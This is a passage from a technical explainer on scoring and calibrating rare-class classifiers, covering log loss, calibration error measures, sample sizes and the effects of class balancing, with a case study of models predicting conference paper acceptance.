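Treating the two log losses as independent would give a standard error of 0.0025, more than five times the paired one. Both models do badly on the same six accepts, and taking differences removes most of that shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) expresses this reduction as a covariance term subtracted from the variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction "free" and recommends pairing wherever practical.

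Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 accepts and the 20 flagged rejects, which supply 99.9% of the sum of squared differences. If the true difference is as large as the observed one, a developer would need about 25,000 cases, including 50 accepts, to have an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, studied the same problem with two forecasts for 10,000 combinations of place and period. The true probability of an earthquake in each was 0.1%, so about ten were expected. One forecast gave the true probability and the other gave a third of it. With exact 95% intervals for the difference in score, log loss favoured the correct forecast in 30% of tests and the wrong one in 0.05%. In the remaining 70%, the interval included zero. The Brier score was inconclusive more often,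 in 79% of tests.

The formula above also assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful with so few accepts. Serafini and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating earthquakes from a five-year forecast for Italy with 8,993 map cells. For log loss, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference 88% to 96% of the time, usually less than 95%. They judged the approximation acceptable for log loss but rejected it for the Brier score.

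Confident mistakes can increase the standard error further. In the version where E gives one accept a probability of one in 10 million, that case alone raises it from 0.00046 to 0.0011. If the test set happens to contain no such accept, neither the log loss nor its standard error shows that the model makes predictions of this kind.

The cases must also be independent. If one programmer supplies hundreds of them, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends a clustered standard error for related questions, and the same method works here with the cases grouped by programmer.

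### Class-averaged log loss

Some researchers give the two classes equal weight, as balanced accuracy does:

$$\text{class-averaged log loss} = \tfrac12 L_A + \tfrac12 L_R$$

This estimates the log loss the same model would have if half the cases were accepts and its predictions within each class stayed the same. Its baseline is always 0.693, the log loss from predicting 50% every time.

Equal weighting changes which probabilities score best. In a test set with prevalence π, it multiplies the weight of each accept by $1/(2\pi)$ and that of each reject by $1/(2(1-\pi))$. For a group of cases with true probability $p$, setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero gives the best report $q$:

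$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At 1% prevalence, class-averaged log loss is minimized by reporting 50% for a case whose true probability is 1%, and 92% for one whose true probability is 10%. These probabilities would be correct if half the population were positive. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the same adjustment to move a model to a new class mix. Class-averaged log loss is not proper for the original population because these reports are far too high there.

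At 1% prevalence, forecasting the base rate for every case gives a class-averaged log loss of 2.31, more than three times the 0.69 from forecasting 50% every time. Models E and F score 1.38 and 1.42, also worse than the 50% forecast, despite their skill scores of 0.49 and 0.43. Multiplying E's odds by 499, the number of rejects per accept, reduces its class-averaged log loss to 0.36 without adding any information about the cases.

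In *Results of the ICR Kaggle Competition* (2023), an entrant in a 2023 competition to predict age-related conditions reports mistakenly optimising ordinary log loss on very unbalanced data when the rules specified the balanced version. The entry scored 0.88, compared with the winner's 0.30 and the 0.69 that answering 50% every time would have scored. However, the entrant doubts that using the right measure would have helped much.

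Class-averaged log loss makes more sense when a system leaves the prevalence out of its output. Forensic systems that compare voices or writing styles often report a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable the evidence is if both samples come from the same person than if they don't. The court supplies the prior odds. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) traces the standard measure, $C_{llr}$, to Brümmer and du Preez in 2006. It is log loss with even prior odds, so the probability of a common source is LR/(1 + LR):

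$$C_{llr} = \frac12\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{\text{same}}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR}\right) + \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{\text{different}}\log_2(1+LR)\right]$$

$N_s$ and $N_d$ are the numbers of same-source and different-source pairs. With base-2 logarithms, a system that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) uses the measure for pairs of texts and cites a 2024 review in which every publication on stylometric analysis reported it. Equal weights suit this work because researchers choose how many pairs of each kind to construct, so the prevalence in the test set is largely arbitrary.

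The weights need not be equal. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) also reports a version with 1% of the weight on same-speaker pairs, to represent uses in which genuine matches are rare. Weights that match the intended use are better than equal weights chosen by habit, provided that the probabilities are adjusted to the same class mix.

Reweighting doesn't reduce sampling error, because $L_A$ is still an average over the same few accepts. For model E, the standard error is about 26% of the log loss for both the ordinary and class-averaged versions.

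## How is calibration checked when one class is rare?

Log loss rises whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low, so it can't show which way they are wrong. The direction matters when people use the probabilities to make decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The models had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the traditional risk threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would select 110.

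Van Calster and colleagues describe four increasingly strict levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires the average prediction to equal the prevalence. Weak calibration also requires that predictions are, on average, neither too extreme nor too close to the average. Moderate calibration, which is what "calibration" usually means, requires predictions to match observed frequencies at every predicted probability. Strong calibration requires the same for every possible combination of inputs, which no real model achieves.

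### Average prediction, intercept and slope

The simplest check divides the actual number of positives by the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities. This observed-to-expected ratio is above 1 if the probabilities are too low on average and below 1 if they are too high. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, it was 1.23. When positives are rare, their number typically varies by chance by roughly the square root of the expected number. If a calibrated model's probabilities sum to 100, the actual number of positives will usually be between 80 and 120.

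The next check is a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions. If $c$ is the actual share of accepts among cases with prediction $p$, the regression assumes that:

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fitted $b$ is the calibration slope. To get the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes $b$ at 1 and fits only $a$. A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A positive intercept means the probabilities are too low overall, and a negative one means they are too high. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, as with an overfitted model, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

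The 2024 guide by Van Calster and colleagues reports an intercept of 0.81 for ADNEX, so its predicted odds needed to be multiplied by about 2.2. Its slope was 0.93 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its predictions was about right. The 2019 article describes a worse case, a model of coronary artery disease tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63, so its predicted risks were too high and too extreme.

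These checks suit a rare class because they use every case to estimate one or two numbers and need no bins. They also work on the log-odds scale, where predicting half the true risk is about as large an error when that risk is 1% as when it is 10%. But errors at different levels of predicted risk can cancel, so an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 don't guarantee that the predictions match the observed frequencies across the whole range.

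### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows calibration across the whole range of predicted probabilities. It plots the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of accepts on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. Points above it mean that the probabilities are too low, and points below it mean that they are too high. One diagram is enough for a binary classifier because the curve for rejects mirrors the curve for accepts, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes.

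The analyst usually sorts the cases into five or ten bins by prediction and plots each bin's average prediction against its share of accepts. The plot depends on the choice of bins, and a bin's average can hide large differences between its predictions. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) states that a diagram with a fixed number of bins describes the binned predictions exactly, but not the original ones.

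Isotonic regression sets the groups by a rule instead of leaving them to the analyst. It finds the probabilities with the lowest squared error against the outcomes, on the condition that they never fall as the model's prediction rises. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with each case in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher share of accepts than the group with the next-highest predictions above it, the algorithm merges the two.

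Suppose five cases, sorted from lowest to highest prediction, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The second case's share of positives is 1 and the third's is 0, so they merge into a group with a share of 1/2. The fourth case's share is 0, so it joins the group and the share falls to 1/3. The fitted probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1.

A plot of these fitted values against the model's predictions is called a CORP reliability diagram. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) explains that the first three letters stand for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible" and the P for the name of the algorithm. Two analysts with the same data will get the same diagram.

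The number of rare-class examples limits how much detail isotonic regression can show. Every group with a share of accepts above zero must contain at least one accept, so a test set with 20 accepts produces at most 21 groups, and some of them may be tiny. If all the predictions are below 10%, they and the matching frequencies fill only the bottom-left hundredth of a plot where both axes run from 0 to 1. Logarithmic axes spread them out.

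The same fitted curve can recalibrate the model. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that, for binary outcomes, this recalibration on fresh data brings the expected calibration error towards zero as the sample grows. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the sixth root of the sample size, so halving it takes about 64 times as many cases.

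### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. With $n_b$ of the $N$ cases in bin $b$, an average prediction of $\bar p_b$ and a share of accepts of $\bar y_b$, it is:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\bigr|$$

The usual choice is 10 or 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1. Taking the absolute value of the error removes information about whether the predictions are too high or too low, which the diagram shows.

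The original version, above, uses the probability of the positive class. A second version, designed for problems with many classes, uses the confidence, which is the probability of the label the model chose. It compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of those labels that are correct. Ferrer finds it "quite unfortunate" that some researchers apply the confidence version to binary problems, where the original works better.

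The confidence version of ECE can miss a model that consistently favours one class. Suppose a model gives 1,000 cases a 10% probability of being accepts, and 200 of them are accepts. It gives another 1,000 cases a 90% probability, and all of them are accepts. Its probabilities are ten percentage points too low in both groups, so the original ECE is 0.10. But its confidence is 90% for all 2,000 cases, and its predicted labels are correct for 800 rejects and 1,000 accepts, which is also 90%, so the confidence ECE is zero.

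Ferrer's 2022 simulation shows a similar failure with ten classes. One class made up 90% of the 100,000 cases, but Ferrer computed probabilities as if a different class made up 90%. Accuracy dropped from 97.3% to 88.9%, which is lower than always choosing the common class would achieve. Confidence ECE rose only from 0% to 2%. The problem was visible in the proper scores, where calibration loss made up 74% of the log loss and 76% of the Brier score. Temperature scaling then reduced confidence ECE to 1% but left the 74% and 76% shares unchanged.

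### A worked case at 1% prevalence

The original version of ECE also has problems with rare classes. Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, 100 of which are accepts. A low-risk group of 8,000 cases contains 40 accepts (0.5%), and the other 2,000 cases contain 60 (3%). The table compares five sets of invented predictions, with the low-risk group's probability first.

| Predictions | Average | Intercept | Slope | ECE, ten equal-width bins | Log loss |
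|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.5% and 3% | 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0521 |
| Halved: 0.25% and 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.005 | 0.0541 |
| Doubled: 1% and 6% | 2% | −0.71 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0553 |
| Base rate: 1% for all | 1% | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0.0560 |
| Reversed: 1.2% and 0.2% | 1% | 0 | −1.01 | 0 | 0.0650 |

Every prediction is below 10%, so all 10,000 cases fall in the first bin, and ECE compares only the average prediction with the prevalence. The reversed model gives the lowest probabilities to the cases with the highest risk, yet its ECE is zero because its average prediction equals the prevalence. Its calibration slope is negative, which shows that the predictions run in the wrong direction.

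The halved and doubled models have ECEs of 0.005 and 0.010, which would count as excellent on balanced data. Even a model that gave every case a probability of zero would have an ECE of only 0.010, although its log loss would be infinite. The observed-to-expected ratios, 2 for the halved model and 0.5 for the doubled one, show the size of their errors clearly.

Bins with equal numbers of cases solve only part of the problem. With five bins of 2,000, the reversed model's ECE rises from 0 to 0.011, because the two groups no longer share a bin. The halved and doubled models keep the same ECE. It measures errors in percentage points, and theirs are small on that scale but large in proportion to the risks. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, give a more extreme comparison. Predicting 0.01% when the true rate is 1% produces a slightly smaller gap than predicting 49% when the true rate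 is 50%.

### Tests on imbalanced datasets

In 2023, Matsubara and colleagues trained logistic regressions on simulated data and evaluated them on data with the same prevalence or a different one. They computed expected calibration error (ECE) and their own measure, test-based calibration error (TCE), which is the percentage of predictions that a statistical test rejects as inconsistent with the outcomes in the same bin.

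| Prevalence in training | Prevalence in testing | ECE | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0138 | 7.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.0963 | 96.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0017 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0139 | 92.3% |

The model in the last row predicts risks about half as large as they should be, yet its ECE is almost the same as that of the well-calibrated model in the first row.

They found the same pattern in real data. On a dataset of web pages, five models had reassuringly low ECEs, between 0.004 and 0.023, but TCE rejected between 40% and 99.7% of their predictions. On the abalone dataset, a random forest had the lowest ECE of five models, but TCE rejected 34% of its predictions, compared with only 4% of a neural network's.

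The TCE percentages probably exaggerate the problem. The test compares each prediction with the share of accepts in a whole bin, which may hold up to a fifth of the cases, so it can reject a correct prediction that differs from its neighbours. In large test sets it also rejects predictions that are only slightly wrong, and Van Calster and colleagues raise this objection to calibration tests in general. The results therefore show that a small ECE is no evidence of good calibration on imbalanced data, but they don't show how much harm the errors would do.

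*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of imbalanced data, still computes ECE with ten equal-width bins, but it also reports the Brier score and reliability diagrams. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, states that papers usually report the confidence version of ECE.

Some researchers compute calibration error separately for each class. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports much larger errors for the positive class than for the negative class in clinical data, regardless of the number of bins. These errors depend on how the analyst divides the cases. Dividing them by true class would make even perfectly calibrated probabilities look miscalibrated, because every positive case has an outcome of 1 and a calibrated model may have given it a probability of 3%.

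### Newer measures

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to replace binned ECE. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) starts from a known proof that no method can reliably estimate the true ECE for every model, however large the test set. This is because the true frequency of positives could jump between neighbouring predictions in a pattern too fine to detect from any sample.

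Their alternative, rankECE, sorts the cases by prediction and multiplies each case's error by the next one's:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(y_i-p_i)(y_{i+1}-p_{i+1})$$

If the model is calibrated, neighbouring errors are independent and each averages zero, so their products average zero. If the predictions in some region are too low, both the errors there and their products are positive on average. The measure needs no bins, and on average it never exceeds the squared version of ECE. Binned ECE can be zero even when the model is miscalibrated, but with at least four cases, the expected value of this measure is zero only if the model is calibrated.

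A calibration measure without bins still needs enough accepts to detect an error. For the halved model above, rankECE has an expected value of about 0.00005. If the halved probabilities were correct, chance alone would give it a standard deviation of about 0.00007, so rankECE would probably not reveal the error. Counting the accepts would, because the halved probabilities imply 50 accepts, with a standard deviation of 7, and there were 100.

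Two other proposals keep this advantage by adding up errors over a range of predictions. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Cutoff Calibration Error, which is the largest accumulated gap between outcomes and predictions over any interval of predictions. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) recommends the Kuiper metric, which works in much the same way. The paper divides this metric by the standard deviation expected under perfect calibration and includes an extension for low prevalence.

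In the worked case, there are 50 more accepts than the halved model predicts, a gap of 7.1 standard deviations. The reversed model predicts 4 accepts among the 2,000 high-risk cases, but there are 60, a gap of 56, or 5.6 of that model's standard deviations. A calibrated model would typically score about 1.6, so this measure detects both errors, including the one that received a perfect ECE.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses recalibration instead. It fits a recalibration function on part of the test set, then uses that function to indicate whether each prediction in the rest should be higher or lower. The estimate is the average error in the indicated direction. A poor recalibration function can only make the estimate too small on average, while random noise makes binned ECE too large.

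V-ECE was tested on 176 binary classifiers, using simulated outcomes so that the true error was known. Most estimators that used the same cases for fitting and evaluation overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. However, ECE with 15 equal-sized bins estimated the average absolute error about as accurately as the default V-ECE, so the gain for binary problems is modest.

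Unlike ECE, V-ECE can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. Both terms refer to the class with the higher predicted probability. If accepts are rare and every predicted chance of an accept is below 50%, that class is always reject, so "overconfident" means that the predicted chances of an accept are too low.

### Why calibration can't rank models

In the worked case, the uninformative base-rate forecast has the same intercept and ECE as the correct probabilities. The halved model does worse than the base-rate forecast on both checks, even though its log loss is lower and doubling its probabilities would make it correct. Choosing between the two by calibration error would therefore favor the uninformative forecast over a model that is easy to fix.

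On a finite test set, even the true probabilities won't exactly match the observed frequencies, so a forecaster can sometimes look better calibrated by reporting different probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) finds this flaw in all earlier calibration measures and proposes one without it, an averaged two-bin calibration error. Even a measure without this flaw doesn't rank models by how well they separate the classes.

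Ferrer concludes that calibration measures should be used only to guide development, and that proper scores should decide between models. Lavi and colleagues also prefer log loss and the Brier score for choosing models, because they found that ECE with fixed bins could favour the worse set of probabilities. They add that some recalibration methods work on bins, so an ECE with the same bins tests those methods on the quantity they were fitted to improve.

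Log loss does not show whether a model's predicted risks are too high or too low. In the worked case, multiplying every correct risk by 1.75 gives a log loss of 0.0541, and so does halving every risk. The first model would lead to too many interventions and the second to too few, and only a calibration check can distinguish them. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023), a guide for actuaries, treats whether a model is calibrated and which model predicts better as separate questions that need different tools.

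### How many positive cases does a calibration curve need?

The usual minimum for a calibration curve is 200 positive and 200 negative cases. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) resampled a large dataset to test six medical models and recommended at least 100 positive cases, and ideally 200 or more, in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*. At 1% prevalence, getting 200 positive cases requires a test set of about 20,000 cases.

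Even 200 positive cases may be too few to check calibration precisely. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model of deterioration in covid-19 patients, 43% of whom deteriorated. With 100 patients per test, the observed rate for predictions below 5% ranged from about 0 to 30%. With 200 positive cases, the calibration curves still differed by 15 to 20 percentage points over most of the range of predictions. They settled on 949 patients, including 408 positive cases, which reduced the spread to between 5 and 15 points. *External validation of clinical prediction models* likewise found that 100 or even 200 positive cases can give imprecise results, especially for calibration.

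Riley and colleagues advise calculating the required sample size for each model, since it depends on how widely the predictions are spread. They aimed for a 95% interval for the calibration slope no wider than 0.3. The correct model in the worked case would need about 220 accepts among 22,000 cases to meet that target. A full calibration curve needs more accepts, because each part of it relies on only some of them. If 200 accepts were spread evenly over ten groups, the margin of error for each group's observed rate would be about 44% of that rate.

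Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope for small datasets. With 20 accepts in the test set, the observed-to-expected ratio has the same 44% margin, so it can show that predicted risks are half or double what they should be, but not much smaller errors.

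## What changes when the test set or the training set is artificially balanced?

When accepts are rare, researchers often build a test set with equal numbers of accepts and rejects, because a random sample contains too few accepts to measure recall precisely. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 random cases include about 10 accepts, so a measured accept recall of 80% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. A balanced set of the same size includes 500 accepts, which reduces the standard error to 1.8 points.

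Balancing the test set leaves each class's recall and the AUROC the same on average, as long as the researcher discards rejects at random. Accuracy, precision, F1, log loss and calibration all depend on the class mix, so their values on a balanced set don't apply to the original population.

### Predicting conference decisions

In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained language models to predict whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper. The models receive only the anonymised paper, as extracted text or page screenshots, and learn from the final decision without reviews.

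One dataset contains 25,000 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which makes both accepted and rejected papers public. The other contains about 83,000 papers from the preprint server arXiv. Its reject labels are less reliable, because Konan and colleagues count a paper as rejected if it uses a conference's template but doesn't appear in the proceedings.

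Rejected papers were discarded until each dataset was half accepts, because a model that mostly answers "reject" can have high accuracy at the natural acceptance rate. The table shows results for held-out ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026. The last column, calculated from the recalls on accepts and rejects, gives the accuracy if 30% of papers were accepts, which is close to ICLR's real rate.

| | Accept recall | Reject recall | AUROC | Accuracy at 50% accepts | Accuracy at 30% accepts |
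|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer-Vision | 69% | 67% | 0.736 | 68.3% | 68% |
| PaperScorer-Text | 63% | 69% | 0.721 | 66.0% | 67% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, page images | 67% | 65% | 0.672 | 65.6% | 66% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, page images | 49% | 81% | 0.690 | 65.1% | 71% |
| Sonnet-4.6 coding agent | 38% | 85% | 0.711 | 61.2% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 coding agent | 15% | 95% | 0.667 | 55.3% | 71% |
| Always reject | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 50% | 70% |

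Conference decisions are partly random, so an accuracy of 68.3% is better than it may look. In an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Konan and colleagues use that result to estimate that a perfect predictor could reach roughly 80.2% on a balanced set and 83.3% at the natural rate. A logistic regression on simple features such as paper length reached 61.1%. On the arXiv papers, the best PaperScorer model reached 77.5%, compared with 68.5% for the best general-purpose model.

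### Reweighting the results to the real acceptance rate

Accuracy is the average of the two recalls, weighted by the class shares, so anyone can recalculate it for another class mix. With 30% accepts, the GPT-5.5 agent's accuracy is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 95% = 71%. PaperScorer-Vision's is 68%, based on unrounded recalls of 69.2% and 67.4%. The agent therefore leads by 3 points at this share of accepts, although it trails by 13 points on the balanced set. The two accuracies are equal when accepts make up about 34% of papers.

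The agent's 3-point lead is uncertain because PaperScorer's reweighted accuracy alone has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, and the agent's accuracy has its own margin. The lead also depends on treating both kinds of error as equally bad. At a 30% acceptance rate, PaperScorer-Vision makes better decisions if missing an accept is at least 1.2 times as bad as wrongly predicting one. It also has the higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on the class mix. The agent gains at 30% mainly because it predicts accept for few papers.

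Konan and colleagues also report how often PaperScorer-Vision's labels are correct at the real acceptance rate. For ICLR, 47% of its accept labels and 82% of its reject labels are correct. Since fewer than half of the accept labels are correct, always answering reject would be more accurate than using the model. The labels are still informative, because only 31% of all the papers in that test were accepted. On the arXiv papers, 56% of accept labels and 91% of reject labels are correct, and the model's accuracy is about 79%, compared with 75% for always answering reject.

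Konan and colleagues tested the reweighting on separate sets with the natural class mix.

| | Accuracy predicted by reweighting | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, vision | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| ICLR, text | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| arXiv, vision | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| arXiv, text | 71.7% | 72.0% |

The predictions are accurate enough to show that a 13-point lead disappears, but their errors of up to 3 points can be as large as the agent's new lead.

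Reweighting also requires the system to stay exactly the same. In another experiment, Konan and colleagues gave 500 ICLR papers, 30% of them accepts, to a Sonnet-4.6 agent that had to write a full review with its decision. Reweighting the recalls in the first table gives an expected accuracy of 71% for a Sonnet-4.6 agent at that rate, but this one scored 63.0%. Its accuracy rose to 70.6% when it had PaperScorer's prediction as an extra input, compared with 70% for always answering reject.

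### Moving a probability to another prevalence

Probabilities need a different correction from recalls. Let $f_A(x)$ and $f_R(x)$ be the frequencies of the input $x$ among accepts and among rejects. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a case with this input is an accept:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{f_A(x)}{f_R(x)}$$

The prevalence appears only in the first factor. If it changes from π to $\pi'$ and the two frequencies stay the same, the log-odds of every case move by the same amount:

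$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose a model gives a paper a 0.70 probability of acceptance in a population where 50% of papers are accepted. The odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. If 10% are accepted instead, the prior odds are 1/9 rather than 1, so the paper's odds fall to 0.26 and its probability to 0.21.

| Probability at 50% accepts | At 30% accepts | At 10% accepts | At 1% accepts |
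|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Omitting the shift can make a useful model look worthless on log loss. The earlier model, for example, has an accept recall of 80% and a reject recall of 90%, so at 50% prevalence its calibrated probabilities of accept are 0.89 for cases it labels accept and 0.18 for the rest. The next table shows its log loss at lower prevalences, with and without the shift.

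| | π = 10% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced probabilities, unchanged | 0.404 | 0.401 |
| Probabilities after the shift | 0.212 | 0.043 |
| Base-rate forecast | 0.325 | 0.056 |

The model does worse than the base-rate forecast at both prevalences without the shift, and better at both with it. At 1% prevalence, the model's log loss without the shift is seven times that of the base-rate forecast.

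A balanced test set is enough to estimate log loss at another prevalence. The researcher shifts the predicted probabilities to match that prevalence, averages the loss within each class, and weights the two averages by the new class shares. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, by Flores and colleagues, applies the same steps to accuracy. This differs from only reweighting the recalls, because shifting the probabilities can move cases across a fixed threshold and change their predicted labels.

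Konan and colleagues combine the shift with temperature scaling. They divide the model's log-odds by a temperature fitted on validation data, then add the log-odds of the real acceptance rate. For PaperScorer-Vision on ICLR, the temperature is 1.25, so a raw probability of 0.70 becomes 0.47 at an acceptance rate of 31%.

They summarise the shift as lowering calibration error from 0.13 to between 0.02 and 0.03, but the detailed results, from test sets with the natural class mix, show a slightly larger remaining error for the text models.

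| Expected calibration error | Without the shift | With the shift | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, vision | 0.127 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| ICLR, text | 0.128 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| arXiv, vision | 0.132 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| arXiv, text | 0.148 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

Platt scaling does slightly better because it learns the size of the shift from the data. It needs labelled cases with the natural class mix, while the formula needs only an estimate of the acceptance rate, which a conference can take from earlier years. The shifted probabilities are still a little low, averaging 29.3% on ICLR, where 31.3% of the papers were accepted.

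The shift doesn't change the order of the cases, so AUROC stays the same. Whether the labels change depends on the threshold. Konan and colleagues lower the threshold to the acceptance rate, which keeps every label the same, so a paper with a 32% chance of acceptance gets an accept label. Someone who wants the highest accuracy would keep the threshold at 0.5 after the shift. At a 30% acceptance rate, a paper would then need a balanced probability of at least 0.70 to get an accept label.

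### When the classes themselves change

Both corrections assume that accepts have the same distribution of features in the two settings, and that rejects do too. Flores and colleagues call this label shift, and consider it reasonable when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The assumption also holds when a researcher balances a test set by discarding rejects at random, since the remaining rejects still represent the full group.

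The assumption would fail if a conference cut its acceptance rate from 30% to 20% by raising its standards. The conference would now reject the weakest papers it used to accept, so the average paper in each class would be stronger. The shift would still lower every probability, but by the wrong amount for many papers.

Konan and colleagues found a larger failure when they tested the ICLR-trained vision model on the arXiv papers. Its accept recall fell from 69% to 50%, while its reject recall rose from 67% to 78%. Both test sets were half accepts, so prevalence can't explain the change. A new threshold, chosen on a small sample of arXiv papers, raised accept recall above 88% but lowered reject recall below 40% and didn't improve accuracy. The model ranked the arXiv papers less accurately, and neither a new threshold nor a shift in log-odds can correct that.

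### What class weights and resampling do to probabilities

Developers also balance training data, usually so that a model labels more cases as the rare class. They can weight accepts more heavily in the loss, duplicate accepts (random oversampling) or discard rejects (random undersampling). All three methods inflate the predicted odds of an accept.

Suppose the training loss gives each accept $w$ times the weight of a reject, with $w$ above 1. As with class-averaged log loss, the prediction $q$ that minimises the loss for cases with a true probability $p$ is then higher than $p$:

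$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The model's odds are therefore $w$ times too high. Using each accept $w$ times has the same effect as the weight, and keeping one reject in $w$ has the same effect on average. Full balance requires $w = (1-\pi)/\pi$, which is 9 at 10% prevalence and 99 at 1%.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, prove this result for every differentiable, strictly proper loss, so switching from log loss to the Brier score does not prevent the miscalibration. They tested it on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of them labelled as pneumonia. They trained neural networks with 50%, 90% or 99% of the weight on the pneumonia class, where 99% corresponds to $w = 99$. Only the equally weighted network was calibrated. The other two were miscalibrated by almost exactly the predicted amount, and dividing their odds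 by $w$ calibrated them.

The weights in published models can be extreme. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model that weighted people who died by suicide at 124/125 and everyone else at 1/125. If that model minimised its weighted loss, it would predict a 50% risk for a person whose true risk was 1 in 125.

### Experiments with logistic regression

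In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) compared logistic regressions trained on the original data with ones trained on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. SMOTE creates artificial cases on the line between a rare case and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class.

The study simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases and between 3 and 24 predictors. It repeated each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new cases. The main outcome was the calibration intercept, which is negative when predicted probabilities are too high. If balancing multiplies the odds by $(1-\pi)/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the original proportion of positive cases, the intercept should be minus the logarithm of that factor.

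| Prevalence | Intercept expected from the formula | Median intercepts after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. Their median AUROC was never lower than the balanced models'. Undersampling often reduced AUROC, especially at low prevalence, because it discards so much data. At 1% prevalence, it left about 50 of the 2,500 training cases, and an ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors failed to converge.

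Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found the same pattern in data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of them malignant. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every model. The calibration intercepts were about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with balancing. The formula gives −1.44 for the prevalence in the training data. With an intercept of that size, a woman whose true cancer risk was 10% would get a prediction of 32%.

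Errors of that size affect decisions. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus a penalty for false positives that depends on the threshold. At thresholds of 30% or higher, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better than using them.

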